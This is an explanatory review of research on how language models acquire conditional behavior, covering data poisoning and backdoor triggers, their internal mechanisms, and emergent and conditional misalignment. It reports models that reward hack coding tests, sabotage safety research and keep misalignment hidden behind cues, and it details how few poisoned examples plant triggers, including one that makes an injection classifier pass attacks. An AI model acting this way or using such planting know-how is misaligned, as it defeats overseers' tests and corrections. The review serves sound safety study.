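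Park and colleagues asked models trivia questions and, in a separate context, asked whether the model knew the answer. The model earned 1 point for saying no. If it said yes, it earned 2 points if its trivia answer was correct and none if it was wrong. They measured the result with a statistic called d′, which is 0 if the model's yes or no is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, and about 1 if the model is moderately good at telling whether they are correct. Training on this reward with evolution strategies raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. In a smaller model that had learned facts about fictional events, training on real trivia raised d′ for the fictional facts from 0.20 to 0.65.

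Saying yes only when the answer will be correct is a conditional behavior with an internal trigger. The 3-billion-weight model had a weak form of this behavior before training, when it assigned more confidence to a correct answer than to a wrong one about 60% of the time. Training raised this to about 75%.

Their claim about gradients is wrong as stated, however. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly and q the probability that it says yes. The expected reward is

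1 + q(2p − 1).

Its slope is 2p − 1 with respect to q and 2q with respect to p, so the slope in each context depends on the model's behavior in the other. Both probabilities come from the same weights, so backpropagation can go through the two contexts in turn and add the results. Generated text has no slope, so reinforcement learning instead multiplies the joint reward by the slopes of the log probabilities of both answers. Grading the model's trivia answer first and using the grade as the target for the yes-or-no question would be even simpler.

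The claim does hold for targets written in advance, because these go out of date as the model learns or forgets answers. But fixed targets are enough when the right response in each context is known beforehand. Khilar's training scored every example separately and still produced a model that behaves differently after "Quartz ledger:".

Park and colleagues also tried to locate the new ability within the network. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes produced about three quarters of the improvement, and the smallest half added almost nothing. They suggest that a specialized subnetwork might be responsible, but random drift would produce much of this pattern without one. If the useful change were spread evenly over all the weights and were much smaller than the drift, the largest 10% of changes would contain about 44% of it and the smallest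 half about 7%.

### Good variants close to pretrained weights

Evolution strategies combine many random changes, but Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that a single random change is often enough to improve a large pretrained model at a task. They added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and counted how often the score rose by at least a given margin. In Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the fraction of successful changes increased steadily with size. Most successful changes were specialized, and a change that helped with one task often hurt others.

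Gan and Isola turned this into a training method without sequential steps. It tries several thousand random changes, keeps the 50 best models and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. The voting contributes a lot, since the single best model did substantially worse on its own.

The method achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining, and it didn't improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves and then perturbed their weights. When a network had been trained on many kinds of curve, its perturbed versions continued a line in many different ways. When it had been trained only on straight lines, they nearly all continued it the same way. Perturbing an untrained network hardly changed its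 output. So random changes seem to select among behaviors the network has already learned.

Some of the improvements were shallow. On grade-school math problems, 19 percentage points of one model's final accuracy came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in a format the grader rejected. Another 12 points came from problems it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola also considered whether the noise might be breaking a gate. They cite an argument by Tice and colleagues that some models may have learned to underperform on certain tasks, and that random weight changes could restore the hidden ability. They reject this explanation for their own results, partly because the method also improved OLMo3-7B, whose public training data contain no deliberate attempt to make it underperform. Still, noise can remove a conditional behavior without being able to build one.

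The number of trials a random search needs depends on the fraction of changes that work. If 1% of random changes produce a behavior, 300 trials find it about 95% of the time. If the behavor needs two independent features that each turn up in 1% of changes, 300 trials find it only about 3% of the time. Random search therefore has difficulty finding coordinated changes, unless pretraining has already supplied one of the features.

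### Pushing every input the same way

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that fine-tuning mostly activates abilities that pretraining has already formed, which could explain why good variants are so common. To test this, they fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, and split the effect of fine-tuning into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. On 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement.

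They then directly trained a *shift*, a constant vector for each layer that the model adds to its internal activations whatever the input is. Average accuracy was 74.6% with the shift, compared with 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% for the original models.

A constant vector can produce behavior that depends on the input even though it has no gate, because later layers combine it with information about the input. Gröger and colleagues tested this with nine behaviors. Four are traits, such as answering in French, that should appear for any input. Three are transformations, which apply a familiar rule to the input. The other two are arbitrary maps that the model could not have learned before fine-tuning. On its own, the constant part of LoRA kept 88% of the improvement on traits, 92% on transformations and 74% on maps.

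Transformations did as well as traits because the pretrained model can already copy a sentence or find its last word. The maps contain new content that fine-tuning has to supply. A shift can store up to about 200 table entries, but it can't produce entries it wasn't trained on. When Gröger and colleagues trained shifts on 8 of a lookup table's 26 letters, the models correctly answered 28% of prompts containing a trained letter and 0.1% of prompts containing an untrained one.

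A shift also can't supply a detector that the model lacks. In another experiment, the correct answer depended on the number of vowels in a list of made-up words. Gröger and colleagues could not read this number from the original model's activations with a simple linear formula, and a shift trained on the task scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A larger LoRA reached 55% on one model and 52% on another. Gradient descent built part of the missing detector when it could train a change that varies with the input.

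The same difference appears early in pretraining, before the ability to answer in non-Latin scripts has fully formed. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), LoRA, the more flexible change, could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 such scripts, while a shift worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, a shift worked for 38 to 41.

### Which behaviors random search found

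Gröger and colleagues repeated Gan and Isola's random search on these nine behaviors. They tried 300 random changes at each of three noise sizes on almost every model. They scored each variant on 32 prompts and retested the best 20 on 64 new prompts. They counted a variant as an expert if it still wrote fluently and improved the score by at least 0.10.

The table shows how many of the 18 models had an expert for each behavior and the score that a trained shift reached. The score is the gain over the original model for the four traits and the share of exactly correct answers for the other behaviors.

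| Behavior | What the model must do | Score with a trained shift | Models with an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | Answer as a bulleted list | 0.89 | 4 |
| French | Answer in French | 0.43 | 0 |
| Pirate | Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | 0 |
| Grumpy critic | Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | 0 |
| Copy | Repeat the input | 0.99 | 3 |
| Last word | Return the input's last word | 0.85 | 0 |
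| Conditional echo | Repeat the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 5 |
| Cipher | Replace the first letter using an arbitrary code | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lookup | Give the word that an arbitrary table assigns to the first letter | 0.86 | 0 |

Gröger and colleagues attribute the results to the width of each behavior's region, meaning how far they could rotate or rescale the trained shift before it lost half its effect. The search never found an expert among the quarter of model-behavior pairs with the narrowest regions, but found one 17% of the time among the quarter with the widest. No model had an expert for French, pirate or grumpy critic, the three behaviors with the narrowest regions.

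All three traits are unconditional, so a missing gate can't be why the search failed. Part of the reason may be that these traits are scored by how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good pirate answer in different words scores low. The trained shift gained only 0.19 on grumpy critic, so an expert needed more than half of that gain, compared with a tenth of the trained gain for copying.

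Width also can't be the whole explanation. The lookup shift could rotate by about 52 degrees before losing half its effect, further than the shift for any of the traits, yet the search found no lookup expert. A wide region doesn't help much if random changes rarely point toward it. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA with random, untrained weights moved the activations for different task inputs in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84, but that direction had a cosine of only 0.06 with the trained shift. If random changes to all the weights act similarly, most of them move every input in about the same direction, and that direction is usually not useful.

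Conditional echo comes closest to a trigger and a payload, and it had the most experts, 5 of the 12. But these experts may not have a gate. A model that repeated every input would also be correct whenever the condition held, so it could gain 0.10 without one. In three of the five models, the search also found experts at plain copying. Distinguishing conditional echo from plain copying would require scoring the variants separately on inputs where the condition fails.

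A backdoor like Khilar's combines the easy and the hard cases. As with the transformations, the model can already do both parts, reading the phrase and agreeing with a user, but the link between them is arbitrary, as in a lookup table. This table has only one entry, which makes it smaller than any of the nine behaviors. Failure on a 26-entry table therefore doesn't rule out random changes sometimes producing a single link, and 300 trials would often miss a link that appears in one change in a thousand.

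## How language models learn planted triggers

A backdoor like Khilar's needs only one arbitrary link, from a phrase to something the model can already do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples gradient descent needs to make such a link. They planted a trigger during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text.

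Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a payload of 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the link writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly degraded.

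Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models are normally trained on more text, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

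The researchers then resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved checkpoints. This time the payload was a switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Four batches were enough for a high success rate, whether training resumed a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or just before the end. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,000 poisoned examples but only four gradient steps.

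Putting more poisoned examples in a batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Common optimizers such as Adam could produce this effect, because they limit how far a weight moves in one step, no matter how many examples move it in the same direction.

### Fine-tuning, and triggers in released models

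Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, the data also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it.

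They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Passing 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. According to the formulas they fitted to the Llama and GPT-3.5 results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three to five more poisoned examples. Other formulas would fit about as well, so this estimate is rough.

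The order of the data did matter. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning created a backdoor that partly survived the clean examples that followed. When the poisoned examples came after the clean ones, 20 weren't enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but the result suggests that clean fine-tuning can make the link between trigger and behavior harder to learn.

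Two families of released models provide a rougher comparison. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Three Latin words switch the output from English to French, and three others switch it to German. Each poisoned sample appeared only once, and the triggers worked about 99% of the time in the 24-billion-weight model. The reported trigger ratio is about one token in 20,000, or 50 million tokens per trillion.

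*Apertus* (2025) used far fewer examples, including 50 conversations, each twice, in which the assistant answers in German after a fixed string. In preliminary tests of the released models, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the trigger didn't work reliably, and they suggest that it had too few examples. Souly and colleagues also failed to plant a trigger with 100 documents, which matches the number of exposures in Apertus. But later training may have removed a working trigger from the released Apertus models, so this isn't a clean test of the threshold.

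### Why clean data hardly dilutes a trigger

Clean examples have little effect on how the model learns a trigger. Let g be how strongly the model's existing signals respond to the trigger, and let v be the weight that links those signals to the payload. Each example changes v in proportion to the output error multiplied by g. On a clean example g is close to zero, so v barely changes, whatever the error. Nearly all of the change in v therefore comes from triggered examples, and the number of clean examples between them makes little difference.

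The earlier three-weight model behaves this way too. The gated behavior took about 42 units of time to reach half strength when one example in eight contained the trigger, compared with 4.6 when there was no clean data. An eighth of 42 is about 5.3, so both runs used nearly the same amount of triggered data.

If each triggered example slightly strengthens the link between the trigger and the behavior, larger steps should reduce the number of examples needed. Souly and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5-turbo, where increasing the step size sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

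This explanation is only approximate, because the link is stored in the same network as everything else the model is learning. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, and enough clean fine-tuning almost completely removed the one in Llama.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, and that training only on poisoned examples had a small effect. One possible reason is that when every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data shows that the payload depends on the trigger rather than on the task as a whole.

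### Why an inserted phrase is easy to detect

The earlier calculations made triggers look harder to learn than this because they treated a trigger's features as independent. Under that assumption, a gate that checked only one of ten features would be wrong nearly every time it fired.

The tokens of an inserted phrase, by contrast, always appear together, and if they are rare elsewhere, each one predicts the payload almost perfectly. A gate that detects only "ledger" would be right on every poisoned example and wrong only on the few clean examples that mention ledgers. Training therefore doesn't have to cross a plateau to find the whole combination, because detecting any one of the tokens already lowers the loss.

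A language model also has signals for these tokens before anyone plants a backdoor, because it has to tell words apart to predict text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, one Qwen3-8B model learned five triggers at once, each a name linked to a different language. These links form a small lookup table, and the model could already recognize the names and write at least some of the languages.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of particular words, and 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of about 91%. A transformer needs information about the positions of its tokens, and a long input contains positions that a short one doesn't. Input length was therefore probably another signal that training could use without building a detector from scratch.

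### What training builds in Gaperon

The Gaperon models show how a trained model links a trigger to a behavior, at least when the behavior is switching languages. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and an MLP (a small network that works on one position at a time) processes it. Both add their output to the position's vector.

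Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used *activation patching* to find where in a model information about the trigger forms. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase that has the same length as the real trigger but no effect. Then they replaced one component's activity with its activity under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, the information that the trigger was present formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

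Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The trigger's three Latin words make nine tokens. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 gather information from these tokens into the last token's position. No single head supplies more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together supply 20 to 25%. By the final layers, corrupting the last position stops the switch to French, but corrupting the other eight makes little difference.

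The signal then passes through the middle of the network in a form unlike the model's internal activity on ordinary French text. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using this activity. The classifiers recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

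Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as lying at right angles to the model's natural direction for French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal exists, because the French direction is poorly defined in many of the layers concerned. They establish more firmly that the signal is necessary, since corrupting the last position at any layer removes the effect.

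Training built a path from the trigger to the output. To test how much of that path was new, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was actually in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across the two.

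In the 8-billion-weight model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of the ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six shared). Across all three sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-weight model's 1,024 heads would share one head about a tenth of the time.

Removing the shared heads made both ordinary and triggered German harder for the models to predict, as expected if both depend on those heads. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on so much French that it had become a default, but the French result still makes reuse of those heads less certain than it would be from the overlap figures alone.

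Kulumba and colleagues' evidence for reuse comes from the last layer's MLP, which handles the trigger's signal and the signal from ordinary French in the same way. They didn't calculate a head overlap. Both studies support reuse, though they emphasize different parts of the network.

The detector and the response can also be distinguished inside the model. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Other features, in the running vector, did control the change. In the best runs, switching these off cut the rate of triggered French by 79 percentage points, and switching one on made 95% of English prompts continue in French without the trigger.

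For German, the detecting features were about as accurate, but the best controlling feature at the same layer produced German only about 7% of the time on the standard data. German made up less than 1% of the pretraining data. A trigger seems easy to recognize whatever it leads to, but the payload seems easier to switch on if it was common in pretraining.

### A backdoor from one constant vector

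Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, that a model can have most of a gate before training. Their task required Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They froze the model's weights and trained a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP at the last token before the answer.

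The vector was the same for every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still learned the conditional behavior, with about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

Their proposed explanation is based on how attention works. A head at the last position forms a *query*, and every earlier position offers a *key* and a *value*. The head gives each position a score by multiplying its key with the query, turns the scores into shares of attention, and copies the values in those proportions. If the added vector changes the query from q to q + Δ, the score of position j becomes

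q·k_j + Δ·k_j.

The change Δ is roughly constant, but the keys depend on the prompt. If Δ matches only the key of the trigger token, it raises that token's share of attention when the trigger is present and has almost no effect otherwise.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 positions, so the trigger token gets 5%. If Δ raises the trigger's score by 5, its share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 89%. If the trigger token's value already points toward risky choices, the head's output now pushes strongly toward risk. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, no position's score gets this boost and the attention stays even.

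The trained vector contains no gate. The attention head already compares queries with keys, so training only has to find a query change that picks out the right key. Training also has a gradient to follow from the start, because raising the trigger's score by 0.1 increases its share of attention from 5.0% to 5.5%, which makes the risky answer slightly more likely.

The evidence for this explanation is preliminary. Wang and colleagues copied the last token's queries from the original model into the model with the added vector. When they did this at all layers, the trigger stopped working. This shows that the changed queries matter, but not that a particular head finds the trigger or that the trigger's value points toward risk. Replacing every query at the last token also undoes many changes at once.

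Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, asking whether the model could report having a backdoor, as models trained on this task had done in earlier work. The model did worse than it had before training. Models trained with LoRA failed too, so the vector alone can't explain the failure. But the result means that the vector reproduces the behavior only on prompts like those in training, and it may not explain backdoors that generalize further.

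Wang and colleagues found that LoRA had mostly learned to add one constant direction on their other tasks, but they left the backdoor task out of that comparison. So although a constant vector is enough to produce this backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning may produce it in some other way.

### How precisely models learn a trigger

If every token in a phrase predicts the payload equally well, the training data don't determine which of them the gate should require. To test which tokens trained models come to require, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as benign or as *prompt injections*, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. In the poisoned examples, a citation of the same section of the same RFC (a type of internet standards document) came before an injection, and the example was labeled "benign."

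Lelle then tried 42 prefixes in ten categories. The table shows how often the models called an injection benign, by prefix and number of poisoned training examples.

| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| A different RFC citation with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
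| Another authority with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the structure Lelle had expected, something like "a technical authority followed by a section number." Changing the capitalization or spacing made no difference, but citing a different kind of standard in the same format mostly failed to trigger the behavior.

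With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked twice as often as other RFC citations, and with 50 the gap had almost closed. Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal phrase and later settles on the single token. That is plausible, but these results come from separately trained models. Following one model during training would be a better test.

Gradient descent tends to rely on the strongest available signal. Suppose three tokens always appear together, the model's signals for them have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, and the links from these signals to the payload start at zero. Each link grows in proportion to its signal, and each token contributes its link multiplied by its signal, so the contributions grow in the ratio 9:1:1. After training, the strongest token supplies 9/11, or 82%, of the response. That token alone is nearly enough to switch on the payload,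 and the other two together have little effect.

The strongest token depends on the model. When Lelle repeated the test with Llama 3.2 1B, the gate relied on the lowercase word "per" at the start of the same phrase. Prefixes that began with it worked about 90% of the time even when the rest was random, while other prefixes worked about 5% of the time. With a different trigger, made of common words that claimed an administrator's authorization, Qwen learned a combination of several tokens. That gate still worked after some changes of wording but was sensitive to capitalization.

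Kulumba and colleagues found that Gaperon's French trigger works 98.9% of the time with its three words in the original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders. Complete reversal lowers the rate to about 70%. If the tokens inside the words are scrambled too, only 12% of prompts favor French. The gate seems to detect each word as a unit and then add up the evidence, which would explain why word order hardly matters.

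Training data can require a more precise gate by including near misses. Khilar's decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so a gate that responded to either word of "Quartz ledger:" alone would wrongly respond to one of these decoys. Training therefore favored a gate that needs both words.

Models can also learn to respond fairly precisely to a trigger without decoys. In most of the tests by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the payload. When the Pythia models trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, they began to respond to such phrases more often, but their precision improved quickly once clean training resumed. The clean text seems to have taught the models to ignore similar phrases faster than it weakened the backdoor.

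The payload can be imprecise as well. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and, for some of them, tried about 12,000 random vocabulary tokens as triggers. In models trained to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger, many unplanted tokens also worked. In the Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger was only about average in effectiveness. Most models still refused without a trigger, so the behavior was conditional, but fine-tuning had apparently weakened refusal so much that many small changes to the prompt could overcome it.

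### Connecting a gate instead of assembling one

These results suggest that training a backdoor into a pretrained model mostly connects parts that already exist. Hughes and colleagues point out that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" already makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. They say this works by the same kind of mechanism as a backdoor, though it is harmless. Planting a trigger adds one more link to the huge number a model already has between cues and behaviors.

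Khilar's experiments also support this. Khilar froze the model's token embeddings (the vectors with which it first represents each token) in every run. Training still installed the backdoor at full strength when Khilar also froze the first six layers, and the backdoor still worked when the first 13 of 32 layers were frozen. The frozen layers must already have carried enough information about the phrase for later layers to use.

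When Khilar let training change all the layers, the backdoor formed redundantly in the early ones. Restoring any four neighboring layers to their original weights didn't remove it. Removing it required restoring the first 7, 9 or 15 layers at once, depending on the model. Gradient descent could evidently connect the trigger to the behavior in many places.

In the earlier models, how long the behavior took to appear depended mainly on how many parts started out small. Learning a planted trigger in a pretrained model is probably close to the easiest case, with little more than one link missing.

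This also makes planted triggers weak evidence that gradient descent is good at coordinated change. If the model already has a detector and a response, mutation also needs only one helpful change. In the earlier example population, the wait for one helpful mutation is about 1,000 generations, compared with about 2.2 million for two mutations when the first is neutral. Gradient descent still has a large advantage of another kind, because it can set thousands of numbers at once. Wang and colleagues trained a vector with roughly 4,000 entries, and a random vector of that size would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 with the right direction.

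Pretraining had to assemble the detectors and responses, but each was useful on its own. Recognizing rare words and writing French both improve the prediction of ordinary text. Similarly, when digital organisms evolved EQU, most of the instructions they needed were already useful for simpler operations.

It isn't clear that harmful payloads reuse existing parts of the model as much as payloads that switch the output language do. Hughes and colleagues report that backdoors that stop a model from refusing seem unrelated to the internal direction that normally controls refusal. Part of their evidence is that in four of six models, the size of this direction hardly differed between the clean and backdoored versions. This is only weak evidence against reuse, because a trigger could use the direction without changing its size. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors need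 their own circuits.

If the model has no signal for a trigger, training would still have to build a new detector. This was the case in the vowel-counting task of Gröger and colleagues, where a constant shift did little better than guessing. The planted triggers that worked after a few hundred examples were words, names and input lengths, all of which are useful for a language model to represent for other purposes.

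## Conditional behavior that nobody planted

Language models also learn conditional behavior when nobody meant to put a trigger in their training data. The best-studied cases involve *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and the share rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

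So the misalignment was already partly conditional. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common remedies remove it or leave a form that appears only when a cue is present. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

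They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed version. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner. The ordinary versions of these three questions produced no misaligned answers.

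These rates are rough, since they come from only 100 answers per question. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with helpful, harmless chat data. They tested the models with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for answers as a Python string. When 20% of the data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding prompt. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90% insecure code.

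A little benign data was therefore enough to make the models look almost aligned on standard tests, but much of the triggered misalignment remained even with a lot of it. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When its bad data was poor security advice, requests to explain things to a complete beginner triggered the misalignment.

### Why misalignment might end up behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on harmful examples lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by building tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt. Adding benign data reduces the general shift but does not necessarily erase the tendencies tied to prompt features. In an earlier talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans, one of the same researchers, suggested that emergent misalignment occurs because training rewards bad behavior in one domain without any pressure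 to stay aligned elsewhere.

Together, these ideas suggest that gradients from harmful examples push the model toward a behavior, while gradients from benign examples push it back in other contexts. A behavior that depends on context fits both sets of examples.

The earlier model with an ungated payload behaves this way. If 20% of the examples are harmful, the ungated payload first rises to a strength of about 0.2, where the upward push from the harmful examples (0.2 × 0.8) balances the downward push from the benign ones (0.8 × 0.2). The benign examples don't push the gated payload down, so it keeps growing, and the ungated one then shrinks back toward zero.

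The experiments show how the models behaved and how that behavior changed with the data. The opposing pushes are an inference, because Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure the gradients from the two kinds of example or track the two tendencies during training. Their results are also more complicated than this account predicts, since on some questions misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell.

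Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the benign examples are needed. Saxena fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every training answer did so. With that instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 1% without it. Adding benign medical examples hardly changed either rate.

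So a gate can form without opposing pressure from benign examples. One possible reason is that the tags produce a stronger signal than anything present in every prompt, so training relies mostly on them, just as it relies mostly on the strongest token in a trigger phrase.

Misalignment rates can also make a gate look sharper than it is. Suppose the odds of a misaligned answer start at e⁻⁸ to 1, about 1 in 3,000, and training multiplies them by e⁷ when the cue is present. The model then gives misaligned answers 27% of the time. If half of that exponent comes from the cue and half from a general shift, the odds without the cue are e⁻⁴·⁵ to 1, a rate of about 1.1%. The rate can therefore be 27% with the cue and 1% without it even when the gate accounts for only half of the change in log-odds.

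The separation was weaker when Saxena used risky financial advice, with misalignment rates of 6% to 16% without the tags and 21% to 40% with them. This leaves more misalignment for benign examples to reduce. All of these models were trained with LoRA, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

Saxena also concludes that the models responded to the trigger's meaning, because rewording the instruction only halved the effect. But the reworded instructions still named the two tags. In a second test, the trigger was a phrase about looking like a duck, and every variant contained the word "duck." A gate that relied on one or two tokens, like the one Lelle found for "RFC," could have given the same results.

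### Training the misalignment away afterwards

Developers can also add the benign data after the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 benign chat examples. Afterwards, the model looked aligned on standard tests, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but still low.

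This worked far better than mixing the two kinds of data, probably because a mix keeps rewarding the insecure code until training ends. The model was also broadly misaligned when the chat training began, so the payload would have been active in ordinary conversations, where training could correct it. Benign chats would have done much less to weaken a payload that was already behind a gate.

A more realistic experiment had much larger effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The models learned to *reward hack*, meaning they got high scores without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. They also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging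 safety research.

The researchers then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some *agentic* tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

Here the good behavior may be the conditional one. The safety training rewarded good conduct in chats, and the models may have learned to apply it mainly there. Agentic tasks differ from chats much more than a question with a Python template does, which could explain why so much more misalignment survived than in the insecure-code experiment. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, and those differences could have contributed to the result.

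Reward hacking doesn't always lead to misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports evidence of this from models trained only with reinforcement learning.

### Prompts that explain the bad behavior

*Inoculation prompting* adds a prompt during training that requests or excuses the bad behavior, and leaves out the prompt afterwards. The prompt is meant to account for the behavior, so that training changes the model's character less. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

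Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, all tied to a formatting instruction. The models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt included that instruction. The researchers then trained ten more models under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time without the system prompt, but nearly every time when it was restored.

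The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at a substantial rate, even though it means the opposite. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. A different inoculation prompt produced a narrower trigger, and only close paraphrases of that prompt elicited the behavior.

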